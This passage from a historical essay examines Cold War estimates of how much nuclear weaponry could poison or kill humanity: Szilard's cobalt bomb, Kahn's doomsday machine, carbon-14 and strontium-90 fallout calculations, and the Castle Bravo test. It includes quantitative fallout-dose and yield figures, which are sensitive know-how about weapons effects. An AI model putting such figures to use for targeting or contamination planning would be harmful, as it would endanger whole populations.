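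A smaller quantity would be enough to kill everyone in one part of the world, if the attacker could put it in the right place. Time reported in *Hydrogen Hysteria* that Brown, in an earlier Round Table broadcast, had described how the United States might attack the Soviet Union by exploding large hydrogen bombs along a north-south line across Europe. The wind would carry the radioactivity east, where it would destroy all life in a strip 1,500 miles wide, from Leningrad to Odessa, and 3,000 miles deep, from Prague to the Urals. The Soviet Union could do the same to the United States by exploding bombs in the Pacific, a thousand miles off California, and the radioactivity would reach New York in about five days.

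The distances are wrong. Leningrad is about 930 miles (1,500 kilometres) from Odessa, and Prague is about 1,900 miles (3,000 kilometres) from the Urals, so somebody probably confused miles with kilometres. With the correct distances, the strip would have covered 4.5 million square kilometres, which is less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. Covering it as thickly as Szilard assumed would take less than 1 per cent of the cobalt in his calculation.

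Szilard agreed that killing all Russians or all Americans would take far fewer bombs than killing everyone, but he was less confident than Brown that anyone could steer the dust. That depended on questions about the weather which nobody could yet answer. Killing everyone would not require steering the dust, so Brown drew the "ironical conclusion" that it would be easier than killing only some people, and Szilard agreed.

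Like Brown, Teller imagined a continental attack. Laurence quotes him as warning that the whole United States would be in danger if an enemy released radioactivity off the Pacific coast equal to 100,000 or a million times that of the 1946 Bikini tests. The two Bikini explosions together yielded a little over 0.04 Mt, so 100,000 times their radioactivity corresponds to more than 4,000 Mt of fission. Teller thought an attacker could reduce the risk to its own people by choosing substances that would decay before the wind carried them back to its own country.

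*Hydrogen Hysteria* collected the objections of other physicists and compared the alarmists to Chicken Little. The physicists objected that nobody knew how much continued radiation it took to kill a person, or how hydrogen bombs would work. They also argued that a mushroom cloud would be a speck on a map of a continent, and that if it spread far enough to cover one, it would be too dilute to do much harm. Nor, they said, do winds blow steadily from west to east. *Time* concluded that "not for a long time, if ever" would any kind of bomb threaten the life of a whole continent.

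The first objection was fair, and it applies to any estimate of how quickly people would die in Szilard's scenario. The point about the winds was also sound. When the United States exploded the Bravo bomb in March 1954, debris fell on inhabited islands that the planners had expected it to miss.

The same test badly weakened the argument from dilution, four years after *Time* had made it. Some of those islands were about a hundred miles from the explosion, and the people on them became ill. *Time* had reasoned from the explosions of 1945 and 1946, which caused serious contamination only over small areas, but Bravo was about 700 times as powerful as any of them. Dilution makes a cloud harmless only if the cloud held little enough radioactivity to begin with. *Time*'s claim was still literally true, because Bravo's dangerous fallout covered thousands of square miles and the United States covers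 more than three million. But a war would involve many bombs, and by 1955 the American arsenal held nearly two hundred times Bravo's yield, so the claim could no longer reassure people living on a continent.

Bravo also made cobalt less important to the argument, because fission of the bomb's uranium produced lethal contamination far downwind without it. In 1950 Szilard had assumed that a hydrogen bomb would produce dangerous radioactivity only if somebody deliberately rigged it to. He did not allow for the extra fission that weapon designers would add to raise the yield.

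### Herman Kahn's doomsday machine

Brown's question about whether any nation would carry out such a threat came up again ten years later in the work of Herman Kahn, a strategist who had spent the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Kahn thought that an ordinary nuclear war would leave many survivors, but in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he imagined a "doomsday machine" that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off automatically if the enemy attacked. The idea did not depend on cobalt or any other particular means of killing people.

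The computer removes the weakness in Szilard's story, which is that a government losing a war might not carry out its threat. A machine would act automatically, so the enemy has no reason to hope for a bluff. Kahn used the device to test ideas about deterrence. A summary by the Hudson Institute, which he helped found, lists six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. A doomsday machine could do very well on the first three, and perhaps on cost. But it was not controllable, because nobody could limit the killing or call it off after a mistake.

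Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*, a review of a book about Kahn, calls the machine the "ultimate extension" of mutual assured destruction, the policy of deterring an attack by guaranteeing that the attacker would be destroyed in return. But the machine could increase the risk of extinction even if it made war less likely. In the earlier invented example, a 40 per cent chance of war and a 1 per cent chance that war would cause extinction gave a total risk of 0.4 per cent. If the machine cut the chance of war to 4 per cent but made extinction certain when war came, the total risk would be 4 per cent, ten times as high. The machine would have to make war a hundred times less likely to keep the risk the same, and this leaves out the chance that it might go off by accident.

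Laurence had raised a different worry in 1950. He found it inconceivable that any leader of the day would use Szilard's weapon, but thought another Hitler, facing certain defeat, might choose to take the rest of humanity with him. Deterrence would not stop a leader who wanted that outcome.

### Did any state build one?

There is no firm public evidence that any state has built or tested a cobalt bomb. According to the publisher's summary of Macmillan's *Doomsday Men*, a history of the idea, no superpower would admit to having created one. Secrecy makes it hard to be certain, but a weapon cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it, so the lack of any announcement is some evidence that nobody had a working doomsday bomb.

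At least two nuclear tests produced cobalt-60, though neither was an attempt at a cobalt weapon. In September 1957 British scientists at Maralinga, in Australia, put cobalt pellets into a small test to measure its yield. They considered the experiment a failure and did not repeat it. In March 1971 the Soviet Union set off three buried explosions as part of a plan to dig a canal, and their neutrons made cobalt-60 from the steel around the devices. Forty years later the cobalt-60 still supplied about half the gamma dose at the site, where a forest had grown up around the new lake.

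Armed forces had little reason to want a cobalt bomb. In the first hour, fallout from an ordinary thermonuclear bomb is about 15,000 times as intense as cobalt fallout from a bomb of equal yield. After a week it is 35 times as intense, and after about six months the two are equal. From then on the cobalt fallout is more intense, by a factor of 8 after one year and 150 after five. An army that wants to win a war in days or weeks would do better with the ordinary bomb. Cobalt is better suited to keeping everyone off the land for decades, including the side that used it.

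The idea came back in November 2015, when Russian television showed a slide of a large nuclear-powered torpedo called Status-6, later renamed Poseidon. Its stated purpose included creating zones of long-lasting contamination, but the slide did not establish what was in the warhead. The Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, wrote that as far as anyone knew, nobody had ever built a cobalt bomb, but that the torpedo seemed to contain one. A Russian government newspaper had speculated similarly.

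Geist (2016), in *Would Russia's undersea "doomsday drone" carry a cobalt bomb?*, concluded that Russia was probably not pursuing a doomsday bomb, although the torpedo looked like a real research project. He thought cobalt might appeal to a planner who wanted to force people off their land while killing relatively few of them immediately. But nobody could reliably predict where the contamination would go, especially after an underwater explosion, so Russian leaders could have little confidence in the result. Szilard and Bacher had recognized the same problem in 1950.

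The torpedo is better documented than its payload. The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review described it as an intercontinental, nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo, according to the public radio station WEKU (2018). In October 2025 President Putin announced that a Poseidon had run on its nuclear power unit in a test, but this gave no information about cobalt. WEKU cited reports of a yield of up to 100 Mt, and quoted Geist as saying that the area of near-total destruction would be the size of a fairly large metropolitan area. Even at 100 Mt, one warhead would have about a hundredth of the yield implied by Szilard's calculation, and much of the radioactivity from an underwater explosion would stay in the sea.

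## Long-lived fallout: how many bombs would poison the whole world

Szilard's weapon was deliberately rigged to be deadly, but every nuclear bomb produces some long-lived radioactivity, and the finest debris travels around the world before it comes down. If enough bombs exploded in an ordinary war, this global fallout might give people a dangerous dose everywhere, even in countries that took no part. Between 1945 and 1953, scientists working for the American government repeatedly estimated how many bombs that would take. Their answers ranged from ten bombs to billions, partly because they were answering different questions. Some estimated how many bombs would kill everybody, but more often they estimated how many would expose people to more than the tolerance dose for workers, which is far lower.

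### From ten Supers to three bombs per person

In 1945 scientists at Los Alamos estimated that between 10 and 100 Supers (hydrogen bombs) would be enough to endanger humanity. The historian Alex Wellerstein publicised the estimate in 2014. Business Insider's *Here's how many 'super nukes' American scientists thought it would take* includes his explanation that the scientists were imagining bombs of 10 to 100 Mt each, whose uranium would spread radioactive poisons through the atmosphere. The total yield could therefore be anything from 100 to 10,000 Mt.

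The passage Business Insider quotes from the document does not specify a radiation dose. Wellerstein takes "poisoning" to mean a rise in background radiation large enough to interfere with human life through cancers, birth defects and genetic damage. That would be a catastrophe, but many people could survive it. Gizmodo's *In 1945, Scientists Calculated How Many Nukes Could Destroy The World* presents the same passage as an estimate of what would "wipe out the human race". The lower figure matches the "perhaps ten" Supers in the Atomic Energy Commission's 1949 advice to Truman.

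*Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) did specify a lethal dose, 500 roentgens. Frederick Reines, a Los Alamos physicist, calculated how many Nagasaki-type bombs would give everyone that dose, considering only gamma rays from outside the body. In the two cases he thought most realistic, the debris floated between 5,000 and 15,000 feet up (about 1.5 to 4.5 kilometres) or between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, and the air below absorbed nearly all the rays. Even in the lower case, killing everyone would take about three bombs for every person on Earth.

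Reines also calculated how many bombs would be needed if the debris lay evenly on the ground. It would take about 900 bombs to deliver each roentgen, so a lethal dose would take about 450,000, or 9,000 Mt. The American arsenal passed that total megatonnage between 1955 and 1960. But Reines counted the radiation from one hour after the explosions, and debris needs weeks to spread around the world. By the twentieth day it would have given off about 70 per cent of that dose, mostly while still in the air. He acknowledged that the debris would lose radioactivity as it mixed, and thought his results were accurate only to within a factor of 20. In a footnote he added that even doses as low as those from cosmic rays might matter, because they affect the mutation rate in fruit flies.

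His report was secret, and the government finished declassifying it only in 2024.

### Anderson's carbon-14 sum

Reines left out anything people might swallow or inhale. All food contains carbon, and a hydrogen bomb's neutrons turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years. In November 1949, Ernest Anderson of the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory estimated how many Supers it would take to bring carbon-14 up to the tolerance dose. The laboratory made ten copies of his report, which also stayed classified until the 2020s.

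Anderson defined a Super as a bomb of 40 Mt, a thousand times as powerful as the better bombs in the stockpile. He assumed that it released one neutron for every 12.5 MeV of energy and that nitrogen captured all of them:

40 Mt ÷ 12.5 MeV = 8 × 10²⁸ neutrons, and as many atoms of carbon-14.

This comes to nearly two tonnes of carbon-14 per bomb. Cosmic rays also make carbon-14, and Anderson put the natural stock at 2.68 × 10³⁰ atoms. By that estimate, 33.5 Supers would produce as much carbon-14 as exists naturally.

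He pointed out that 33.5 was not a safety limit, because the natural amount is far below tolerance. To find a limit he worked backwards from 0.3 rep a week, the dose then allowed for hospital staff and atomic workers. (A rep was a unit of dose in tissue, roughly equivalent to a roentgen.)

1. A dose of 0.3 rep a week corresponds to about 420 decays of carbon-14 per second in each gram of tissue.
2. Carbon-14 decays so slowly that this requires 1.1 × 10¹⁴ atoms of it per gram.
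3. Fat is the tissue richest in carbon. It would reach the limit when about three in every billion of its carbon atoms were carbon-14.
4. The air would contain carbon-14 in the same proportion if it held 1.02 × 10³² atoms, the output of about 1,200 Supers.

The total yield would be 48,000 Mt, more than twice that of the American arsenal in 1960. Anderson had also chosen assumptions that exaggerated the danger. He assumed that all the new carbon-14 would stay in the air, although by his own figures the air holds only about a seventieth of the carbon that circulates between the air, living things and the sea. Once the new carbon-14 had mixed with all this carbon, it would take some 80,000 Supers to hold it at the limit. He also considered whether some of it might do more harm as carbon monoxide or hydrogen cyanide before turning into carbon dioxide. He found that carbon monoxide didn't matter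 and thought that hydrogen cyanide probably didn't either, but he lacked the data on cyanide to be sure.

Three months later, in the radio discussion with Szilard, Bethe said that the number of hydrogen bombs might become so large that carbon-14 would make life impossible. With enough bombs, that is true. But Anderson had calculated that it would take 1,200 Supers just to reach the workers' limit, which is about 0.15 gray a year. A dose of 4 gray in one year would take roughly 27 times as many, or more than 30,000 bombs of 40 Mt each. Even if Bethe had seen Anderson's calculation, he could not have quoted it on the radio.

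Later evidence indicates that the danger is even smaller. Atmospheric tests eventually released 440 Mt, as much energy as eleven of Anderson's Supers. By his reckoning, they should have added a third to the natural stock of carbon-14, but they added only about 2 per cent, according to von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. One reason is that uranium and lithium in real bombs capture many of the neutrons.

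### Strontium-90, from fireball to bone

Anderson warned that fission products might set a stricter limit than carbon-14. Some designs for the Super would produce about forty times as much fission debris as an ordinary bomb, and he thought biologists understood its effects less well. Officials worried most about strontium-90, a fission product that chemically resembles calcium. The body therefore deposits it in bone, where its radiation can cause cancer. Its half-life is about 29 years, long enough for a child to absorb it the whole time they are growing.

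Strontium-90 also forms in a way that makes it easy for plants to take up, as RAND's *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* (1953) explained. Most of it starts as krypton-90, a gas with a half-life of 33 seconds, which decays to rubidium and then, within minutes, to strontium. By then the solid particles in an air burst's cloud have formed, so the strontium coats their surfaces or dissolves in water droplets rather than being trapped inside the particles. Rain washes it into the soil, grass takes it up, cows eat the grass and children drink the milk.

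At each of these steps living things take up calcium more readily than strontium. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Report on Project Gabriel* (1954) put the reduction in the ratio of strontium to calcium at a factor of 2 between soil and plants, 6 between a cow's feed and its milk, and 2 between food and human bone. Americans got about three-quarters of their calcium from milk and the rest from plants, so the ratio in their bones, as a fraction of the ratio in the soil, would be

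(¼ × ½ + ¾ × ½ × ⅙) × ½ ≈ 0.1.

In the late 1940s nobody had reliable values for these factors, and most of the disagreement about how many bombs would poison the world came from guesses about them.

### Project GABRIEL

In 1949, Nicholas Smith of Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the first reasonably comprehensive study of the problem for the Atomic Energy Commission, under the code name Project GABRIEL. The study was secret, but a much less thorough treatment appeared in 1950 in *The Effects of Atomic Weapons*, an unclassified government handbook.

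In November 1951, after new tests in Nevada and the Pacific, Smith returned to the question. The sum in Smith, *Gabriel Project, Reopened*, starts from four assumptions:

- a 20-kiloton bomb produces 55 grams of strontium-90
- people eat about a thousandth of what falls on the land
- a square mile of land feeds 200 people
- 10 micrograms is about the smallest lethal amount

He concluded that it would take about 100,000 such bombs, totaling 2,000 Mt, to reach lethal levels. He warned that the figure might be a hundred times too low or ten times too high.

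This figure was for death, but it applied only to places with heavy fallout, not to the whole world. Smith's other assumptions give a figure near 100,000 only if the debris falls around a hundred times as thickly as it would if it spread evenly over the Earth. In places with such heavy fallout, gamma radiation would kill people before strontium did. From the exposure at one Pacific test, Smith calculated that by the time repeated explosions had deposited a lethal amount of strontium there, the total gamma dose would be around 15,000 roentgens, or 30 times the lethal dose.

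Smith's result became less accurate as it passed through the government. The Research and Development Board's *Project Gabriel* (1953), a memorandum for a committee on atomic energy, stated that the atmosphere "would become dangerous" after 100,000 bombs of 20 kilotons, and that this figure was probably right to within a factor of ten. It left out Smith's warning that the figure might be a hundred times too low. It also gave carbon-14 as an example of the fission products he had studied, although carbon-14 is not a fission product and Smith's limit came from strontium.

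### Project SUNSHINE and Bethe's memorandum

The General Advisory Committee wanted a better figure from two independent groups. The Atomic Energy Commission could find only one willing outside contractor, RAND, which held a conference on the problem in July 1953. Bethe, Teller and Bacher attended, and RAND also consulted Oppenheimer and Rabi. The chemist Willard Libby, who had developed radiocarbon dating, led the summer's work, known as Project SUNSHINE. The project's report opened with George Bernard Shaw's prediction that atomic bombs would make "an end of ourselves", and added that most of the people behind the project were less pessimistic.

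RAND assumed that people who grew up on contaminated land would have the same ratio of strontium-90 to ordinary strontium in their bones as there was in the soil. RAND therefore didn't have to follow strontium through each stage of the food chain, and the rest was a short calculation.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary strontium in an adult's bones | 0.7 grams |
| Strontium-90 permitted in the bones (1 microcurie) | 5 billionths of a gram |
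| Permitted proportion | about 7 parts in a billion |
| Ordinary strontium available in soil, at 60 pounds an acre over the whole Earth | 3.5 billion tonnes |
| Strontium-90 needed to reach the permitted proportion | 25 tonnes |
| Fission yield needed, at 1 gram per kiloton | 25,000 Mt |

One microcurie was the limit for small numbers of workers. RAND's analysts considered it presumably harmless but suggested that large populations might need a lower limit. Most of their assumptions were pessimistic, so they expected the true yield to be higher than 25,000 Mt. Business Insider cites the same project for the claim that 10,000 Mt of fission would raise radioactivity to "highly dangerous levels", but the 1953 report supports neither the number nor the description.

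Bethe had reached a much lower figure in a memorandum of 24 June 1953, which RAND printed in an appendix. He compared strontium-90 with the calcium in soil instead of the ordinary strontium, and found that about 1,000 Mt of fission would bring people to the tolerance limit. A worked version in *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* gives 800 Mt. This is about thirty times lower than RAND's result because Bethe assumed that bone has the same strontium-to-calcium ratio as soil, while RAND's figures imply that the ratio falls by a factor of about thirty between soil and bone. If it falls by a factor of ten, as the Commission estimated a year later, about 8,000 Mt would be needed to reach the limit.

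Bethe did not believe his low figure of 1,000 Mt. He thought a tenfold reduction in strontium-90 between soil and bone was reasonable, and that the permitted amount could safely be ten times higher. Together, these changes raise the figure to 100,000 Mt.

The widest range, 20 to 90,000 Mt, came from GABRIEL. *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* restated Smith's results for fallout spread evenly over the world, which gave between 40,000 and 180 million Mt for a lethal level. Smith's lethal level, 10 micrograms of strontium-90, has an activity of about 2,000 microcuries, so RAND's analysts divided both ends by 2,000 to get a range for the tolerance limit. The range was so wide because it combined the lowest figure from 1951 with the highest from 1949. Smith's highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 1,000 in 1951 and a factor of 64 in 1949, when he also made separate calculations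 for people whose bodies absorb a lot of calcium and people whose bodies absorb little.

| Estimate | Hazard | Level | Bombs or yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945 | Debris from Supers | Danger to humanity, undefined | 10 to 100 Supers (100 to 10,000 Mt) |
| Reines, 1947 | Gamma rays, debris on the ground | Death | 450,000 bombs (9,000 Mt) |
| Reines, 1947 | Gamma rays, debris high in the air | Death | About 3 bombs per person, or more |
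| Anderson, 1949 | Carbon-14 | Tolerance | 1,200 Supers (48,000 Mt) |
| Smith, 1951 | Strontium-90 under heavy fallout | Death | 100,000 bombs (2,000 Mt) |
| Smith, restated by RAND | Strontium-90 worldwide | Tolerance | 20 to 90,000 Mt |
| Bethe, June 1953 | Strontium-90 worldwide | Tolerance | 1,000 Mt |
| RAND, August 1953 | Strontium-90 worldwide | Tolerance | More than 25,000 Mt |

The gap between a tolerable dose and a lethal one was uncertain. The best evidence came from 78 people with radium in their bodies. Some had swallowed it while painting luminous dials, and others had received it from doctors. Animal experiments suggested that strontium-90 was about a tenth as harmful as radium for the same activity. From this the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission estimated that 1 microcurie of strontium-90 in the body would be safe, 5 would begin to cause visible changes in bone, and 50 to 200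 might kill half the people carrying it within 20 years. At 8,000 Mt per microcurie, giving everyone even 50 microcuries would take 400,000 Mt, and half the population would still be alive after 20 years.

But 50 to 200 microcuries is much less than the 2,000 that Smith had treated as lethal. If 20 Mt had been enough to reach the tolerance limit, 1,000 to 4,000 Mt might have killed half the population over 20 years. The United States had about 2,900 Mt by 1955. An official who took the most pessimistic value at every step could not have ruled out a worldwide disaster from strontium-90 in an ordinary war.

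RAND recommended a worldwide survey to settle the question by measurement. The Commission's laboratories began analysing soil, milk, cheese and human bones from about 20 countries, although secrecy made it harder to get suitable samples. The bones of stillborn babies in Chicago averaged 0.14 units, on a scale where the tolerance limit was 1,000. This did not yet disprove the lowest estimates, because much of the debris from the Mike test was still in the stratosphere. By 1962, however, tests had released many times 20 Mt of fission without bringing the general population anywhere near the limit.

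RAND issued an unclassified edition of its report about three years after the original. By then Libby's estimate of the tolerance limit was lower than RAND's, mainly because soils contained less available strontium than the project had assumed.

### Mutations and the dispute over testing

Geneticists worried about radiation doses far too small to make anyone ill. Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, argued that nearly all mutations with a noticeable effect are harmful and that no dose is too small to cause some. A harmful mutation can pass down the generations until it contributes to an early death or a failure to have children. Muller feared that a population that gained mutations faster than it lost them would slowly decline.

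A single war would have less effect than this suggests. Suppose a harmful mutation lasts 40 generations on average before it disappears. The population then carries about 40 generations' worth of mutations at any time. If radiation doubled the mutation rate for one generation, it would add about one-fortieth to the total, and the addition would disappear over the following centuries. Many people would suffer, but the harm would fall well short of extinction. The decline that Muller feared would require high exposure in every generation.

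In June 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council published separate reports on radiation. According to both, the dose needed to double the human mutation rate probably lay between about 30 and 80 roentgens per generation. The American geneticists, including Muller, recommended keeping the average dose to the reproductive organs from artificial sources below 10 roentgens by age 30. They expected fallout from continued testing to contribute about a tenth of a roentgen over 30 years, compared with about 3 from medical X-rays. At that level testing did not threaten the survival of the species, but it could still harm many people.

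The argument over tests depended on that number. Teller was promoting "clean" bombs, which would get nearly all their energy from fusion and so produce few fission products. He helped persuade President Eisenhower not to accept a test ban. In December 1957 the Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii replied that even a pure fusion bomb would make carbon-14, which would remain in living things for thousands of years. In June 1958 he attacked *Our Nuclear Future*, a book by Teller and the physicist Albert Latter, for playing down the harm from fallout, and urged concern for the "illness of the twentieth generation".

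Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published his own calculation in the same issue of the Soviet journal *Atomic Energy*. As von Hippel recounts, Sakharov assumed that tests so far had released 50 Mt and that the future population would be 30 billion, then added up the doses from carbon-14 over all the generations it would affect. He estimated that it would seriously harm about 40 people a year at first, that this number would fall slowly as the carbon-14 decayed, and that the total would be around 330,000. A few months later the American chemist Linus Pauling estimated that carbon-14 from 30 Mt of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects, 170,000 stillbirths, and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborns.

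Pauling and Sakharov counted victims over thousands of years, while their opponents emphasised how little tests raised any one person's risk. The same calculation can support both positions. Forty victims a year among 30 billion people is a yearly risk of one in 750 million for each person, which almost anyone would ignore in daily life, but over thousands of years it adds up to hundreds of thousands of victims. More precise physics would not have settled whether the total matters more, because that is partly an ethical question.

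Scientists also disagreed about whether very small doses do any harm. Sakharov and Pauling assumed that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Scientists still generally use this assumption to estimate the risks of low doses, but no study could detect the predicted cases among the far larger number of cancers and birth defects with other causes. Using modern estimates of cancer risk, von Hippel calculates that carbon-14 from all atmospheric tests will eventually harm between 1.3 and 5.2 million people. Sakharov's result, scaled up to the same 440 Mt of testing, is 3 million. He assumed a larger future population and a lower risk of cancer, and the two differences roughly cancelled out.

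The harm estimated by Sakharov's method is also far from extinction. For a 10,000 Mt war, 200 times the yield he considered, the method gives 8,000 victims a year in a population of 30 billion.

Later evidence has supported the fear of hereditary damage less than the fear of cancer. Between 1948 and 1954 the geneticists James Neel and William Schull studied about 70,000 births in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and found no clear increase in malformations or stillbirths among the children of survivors. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence again in 2006 and still found no demonstrable hereditary effect in these families. A small effect could escape detection, and experiments on mice show that radiation does cause inherited mutations. On that basis the Academies estimated that a dose of one sievert to the parents would cause hereditary disease in 0.3 to 0.47 per cent of the next generation.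 (For gamma and beta rays, a sievert is equivalent to a gray.) Sakharov had assumed about 1 per cent. If doses that parents survive could cause enough hereditary damage to threaten human reproduction, that damage should have been obvious in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Scaling up from the tests

The atmospheric tests amounted to an experiment in global fallout, so their measured effects offer a check on the early estimates. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) put the collective dose from their fission products at 4 million person-sieverts, a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed. The committee used the world population of 1963, which was 3.2 billion:

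4 million person-sieverts ÷ 3.2 billion people = 1.25 millisieverts each.

About 190 of the 440 Mt came from fission. A war with 10,000 Mt of fission would release about 53 times as much. If the fallout behaved the same way, the average dose would be about 66 millisieverts.

Carbon-14 adds little to a person's lifetime radiation dose. UNSCEAR estimated that carbon-14 from the tests would give a world of 10 billion people a collective dose of 26 million person-sieverts, or 2.6 millisieverts each. This total covers all future generations, and 90 per cent of it will come after 2050. If fusion doubled the war's total yield to 20,000 Mt, carbon-14 would contribute roughly another 12 millisieverts over the first several decades.

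The two together come to about 0.08 sieverts, a fiftieth of the lethal dose of 4 gray. People would receive it over years, which makes it less dangerous still. But at the 2006 review's cancer risk of 5 to 20 per cent per sievert, it would cause 12 to 48 million extra cancers, about half of them fatal, in a population of 3 billion.

Debris from a war might come down sooner than debris from the largest tests, while it was more radioactive. The Commission's 1954 report includes figures that allow for this, based on the assumptions that the bombs explode in the northern temperate zone, that most of the debris comes down there, and that buildings block 70 per cent of the gamma rays. If the fallout arrived after 20 days, 10,000 Mt of fission would give people in that zone an average external dose of about 0.17 gray. Someone who never went indoors would get about 0.6 gray, or a little over 2 gray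 in a place with four times the average fallout. The highest of these doses might kill some people, but most would survive.

Children would fare worse, because they would also take in fallout with their food. By the same figures, an infant's skeleton would receive about 2 gray over a lifetime from strontium-90, mostly from debris that had settled directly on leaves. This is roughly the dose from carrying 3 or 4 microcuries for 20 years, an amount above the workers' limit but well below the 50 microcuries the Commission thought might be lethal. An infant's thyroid could receive around 14 gray from radioactive iodine, enough to cause many tumours. Families could avoid much of the iodine dose by not giving babies fresh milk for a couple of months, if they knew about the danger and had other food for them.

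A National Academy of Sciences study, described in Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, later used 10,000 Mt as the total yield of a large but less than complete nuclear exchange, and part of that yield would come from fusion. Global fallout would give an average dose of 4 gray only if the fission yield reached about 240,000 Mt on the Commission's figures or 500,000 Mt on UNSCEAR's. Either is at least ten times the total yield of the American arsenal in 1960. Both calculations leave out most of the early fallout, the heavier debris that comes down within about a day of an explosion near the ground.

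## Castle Bravo and lethal fallout from a thermonuclear war

Early fallout is far deadlier than global fallout because it reaches the ground while still intensely radioactive and lands on a much smaller area. The public learned how far it could spread after the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The test, code-named Bravo, was the first in a series called Castle. It produced potentially lethal radiation more than a hundred miles downwind and gave scientists who feared a thermonuclear war a measured case to work from.

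### The test of 1 March 1954

The designers expected Bravo to yield 6 or 7 Mt, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It yielded 15.

The usual explanation is that the designers discounted the lithium-7 in the fuel. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron strikes it. The tritium then fuses with the deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which a fast neutron can break into tritium, an alpha particle and another neutron that can make more tritium. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the story as an example of an incomplete model, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on legal attempts to stop a particle collider, repeats it.

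In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, the Los Alamos physicists Bates and Chadwick (2024) say that lithium-7 does not explain why the designers underestimated the yield by a factor of more than two. They agree that the designers knew little about the lithium-7 reaction. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the likelihood of one form of the reaction at about a seventh of the modern value. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and the Livermore laboratory found much the same. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error in how the designers modelled matter under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be known. Outsiders cannot run the codes, so this correction depends on the word of the two laboratories.

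Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, cite a telegram sent eleven days before the test, in which the bomb's designers gave the scientists in charge an upper limit for the yield that was about as high as the actual yield. Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the bomb would have contaminated the inhabited atolls even at its expected yield, because the size of the cloud does not depend strongly on yield.

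Two earlier decisions did more to cause the accident. The planners did not evacuate the nearby islands before Bravo, partly because monitors had found surprisingly little debris after the Mike test in 1952. They also put the bomb on a coral reef, because their instruments needed pipes more than half a mile long that had to rest on solid ground. The fireball drew up pulverised coral, and the radioactive vapour condensed on particles heavy enough to fall within hours.

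Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed an unexpected shift in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this because the important high-level winds were only about ten degrees off the forecast, which was within the normal error. The planners had known some winds might blow towards inhabited atolls. They had expected the debris to take 12 to 15 hours to reach them and to decay to a safe level on the way, according to *The Bravo Accident*.

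American forces removed 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel from the nearby atolls. In *Experiment in Annihilation*, Laurents (1954) quotes the announcement in which the Commission called the move a planned precaution, admitted that the people had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radiation" and said there were no burns. But many of the islanders developed burns and lost hair. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders were overexposed, many of whom the Americans never evacuated.

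A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, was 80 or 90 miles from the explosion. White ash fell on its 23 crewmen for several hours, and all of them had radiation sickness by the time they reached port. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors attributed his death to radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis, which he could have caught from the blood transfusions used to treat him.

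### Seven thousand square miles

The Atomic Energy Commission took almost a year to publish the extent of the fallout. Its report *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, released on 15 February 1955, described a cigar-shaped fallout area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. In about 7,000 square miles of it, survival might have depended on prompt evacuation or shelter.

The report estimated the dose a person would have received outdoors in the first 36 hours. In a covering statement, Strauss (1955) noted that an ordinary wooden house would halve the radiation level and a basement would cut it to a tenth. The last two columns below apply those factors.

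| Distance downwind | Outdoors (roentgens) | In a wooden house | In a basement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 5,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 100 miles | 2,300 | 1,150 | 230 |
| 125 miles | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 160 miles | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| 190 miles | 300 | 150 | 30 |

A dose of about 400 roentgens over a day or so kills half the people who receive it. The Commission thought that nearly everyone who took no precautions would have been in mortal danger in a belt 140 miles long and up to 20 miles wide. The same was true of about half of such people at 160 miles, and of 5 to 10 per cent at 190 miles. Most people a hundred miles away would have survived in a basement. Three feet of earth would have cut the radiation to a five-thousandth of its outdoor level, or about 1 roentgen even at the nearest point.

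The fallout was also very uneven. One part of Rongelap Atoll, in the north-west, received 2,300 roentgens, but another part farther south received only 150. The islanders lived in the south. If their village had been at the other end of the atoll, Bravo would probably have killed all of them unless help had come within hours.

The Commission called these estimates extreme because it had assumed that people stayed outdoors for a day and a half, but they were too low for people who could not leave the area. Fallout loses about nine-tenths of its intensity each time its age increases sevenfold, so the dose rate falls to a tenth of its 1-hour level at 7 hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. By this rule, someone who stayed outdoors would receive at least the same dose again over the next six months, although the body could repair some of the damage from radiation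 received that slowly.

### Rotblat and the uranium-237

Outsiders had little reason to expect so much radioactivity. In 1950, Bethe had told the public that a hydrogen bomb would make at least as many fission products as the atomic bomb that set it off, and that neutrons would cause the main increase in radioactivity. Government advisers had foreseen in 1949 that a layer of uranium could make the contamination worse, but their report was secret.

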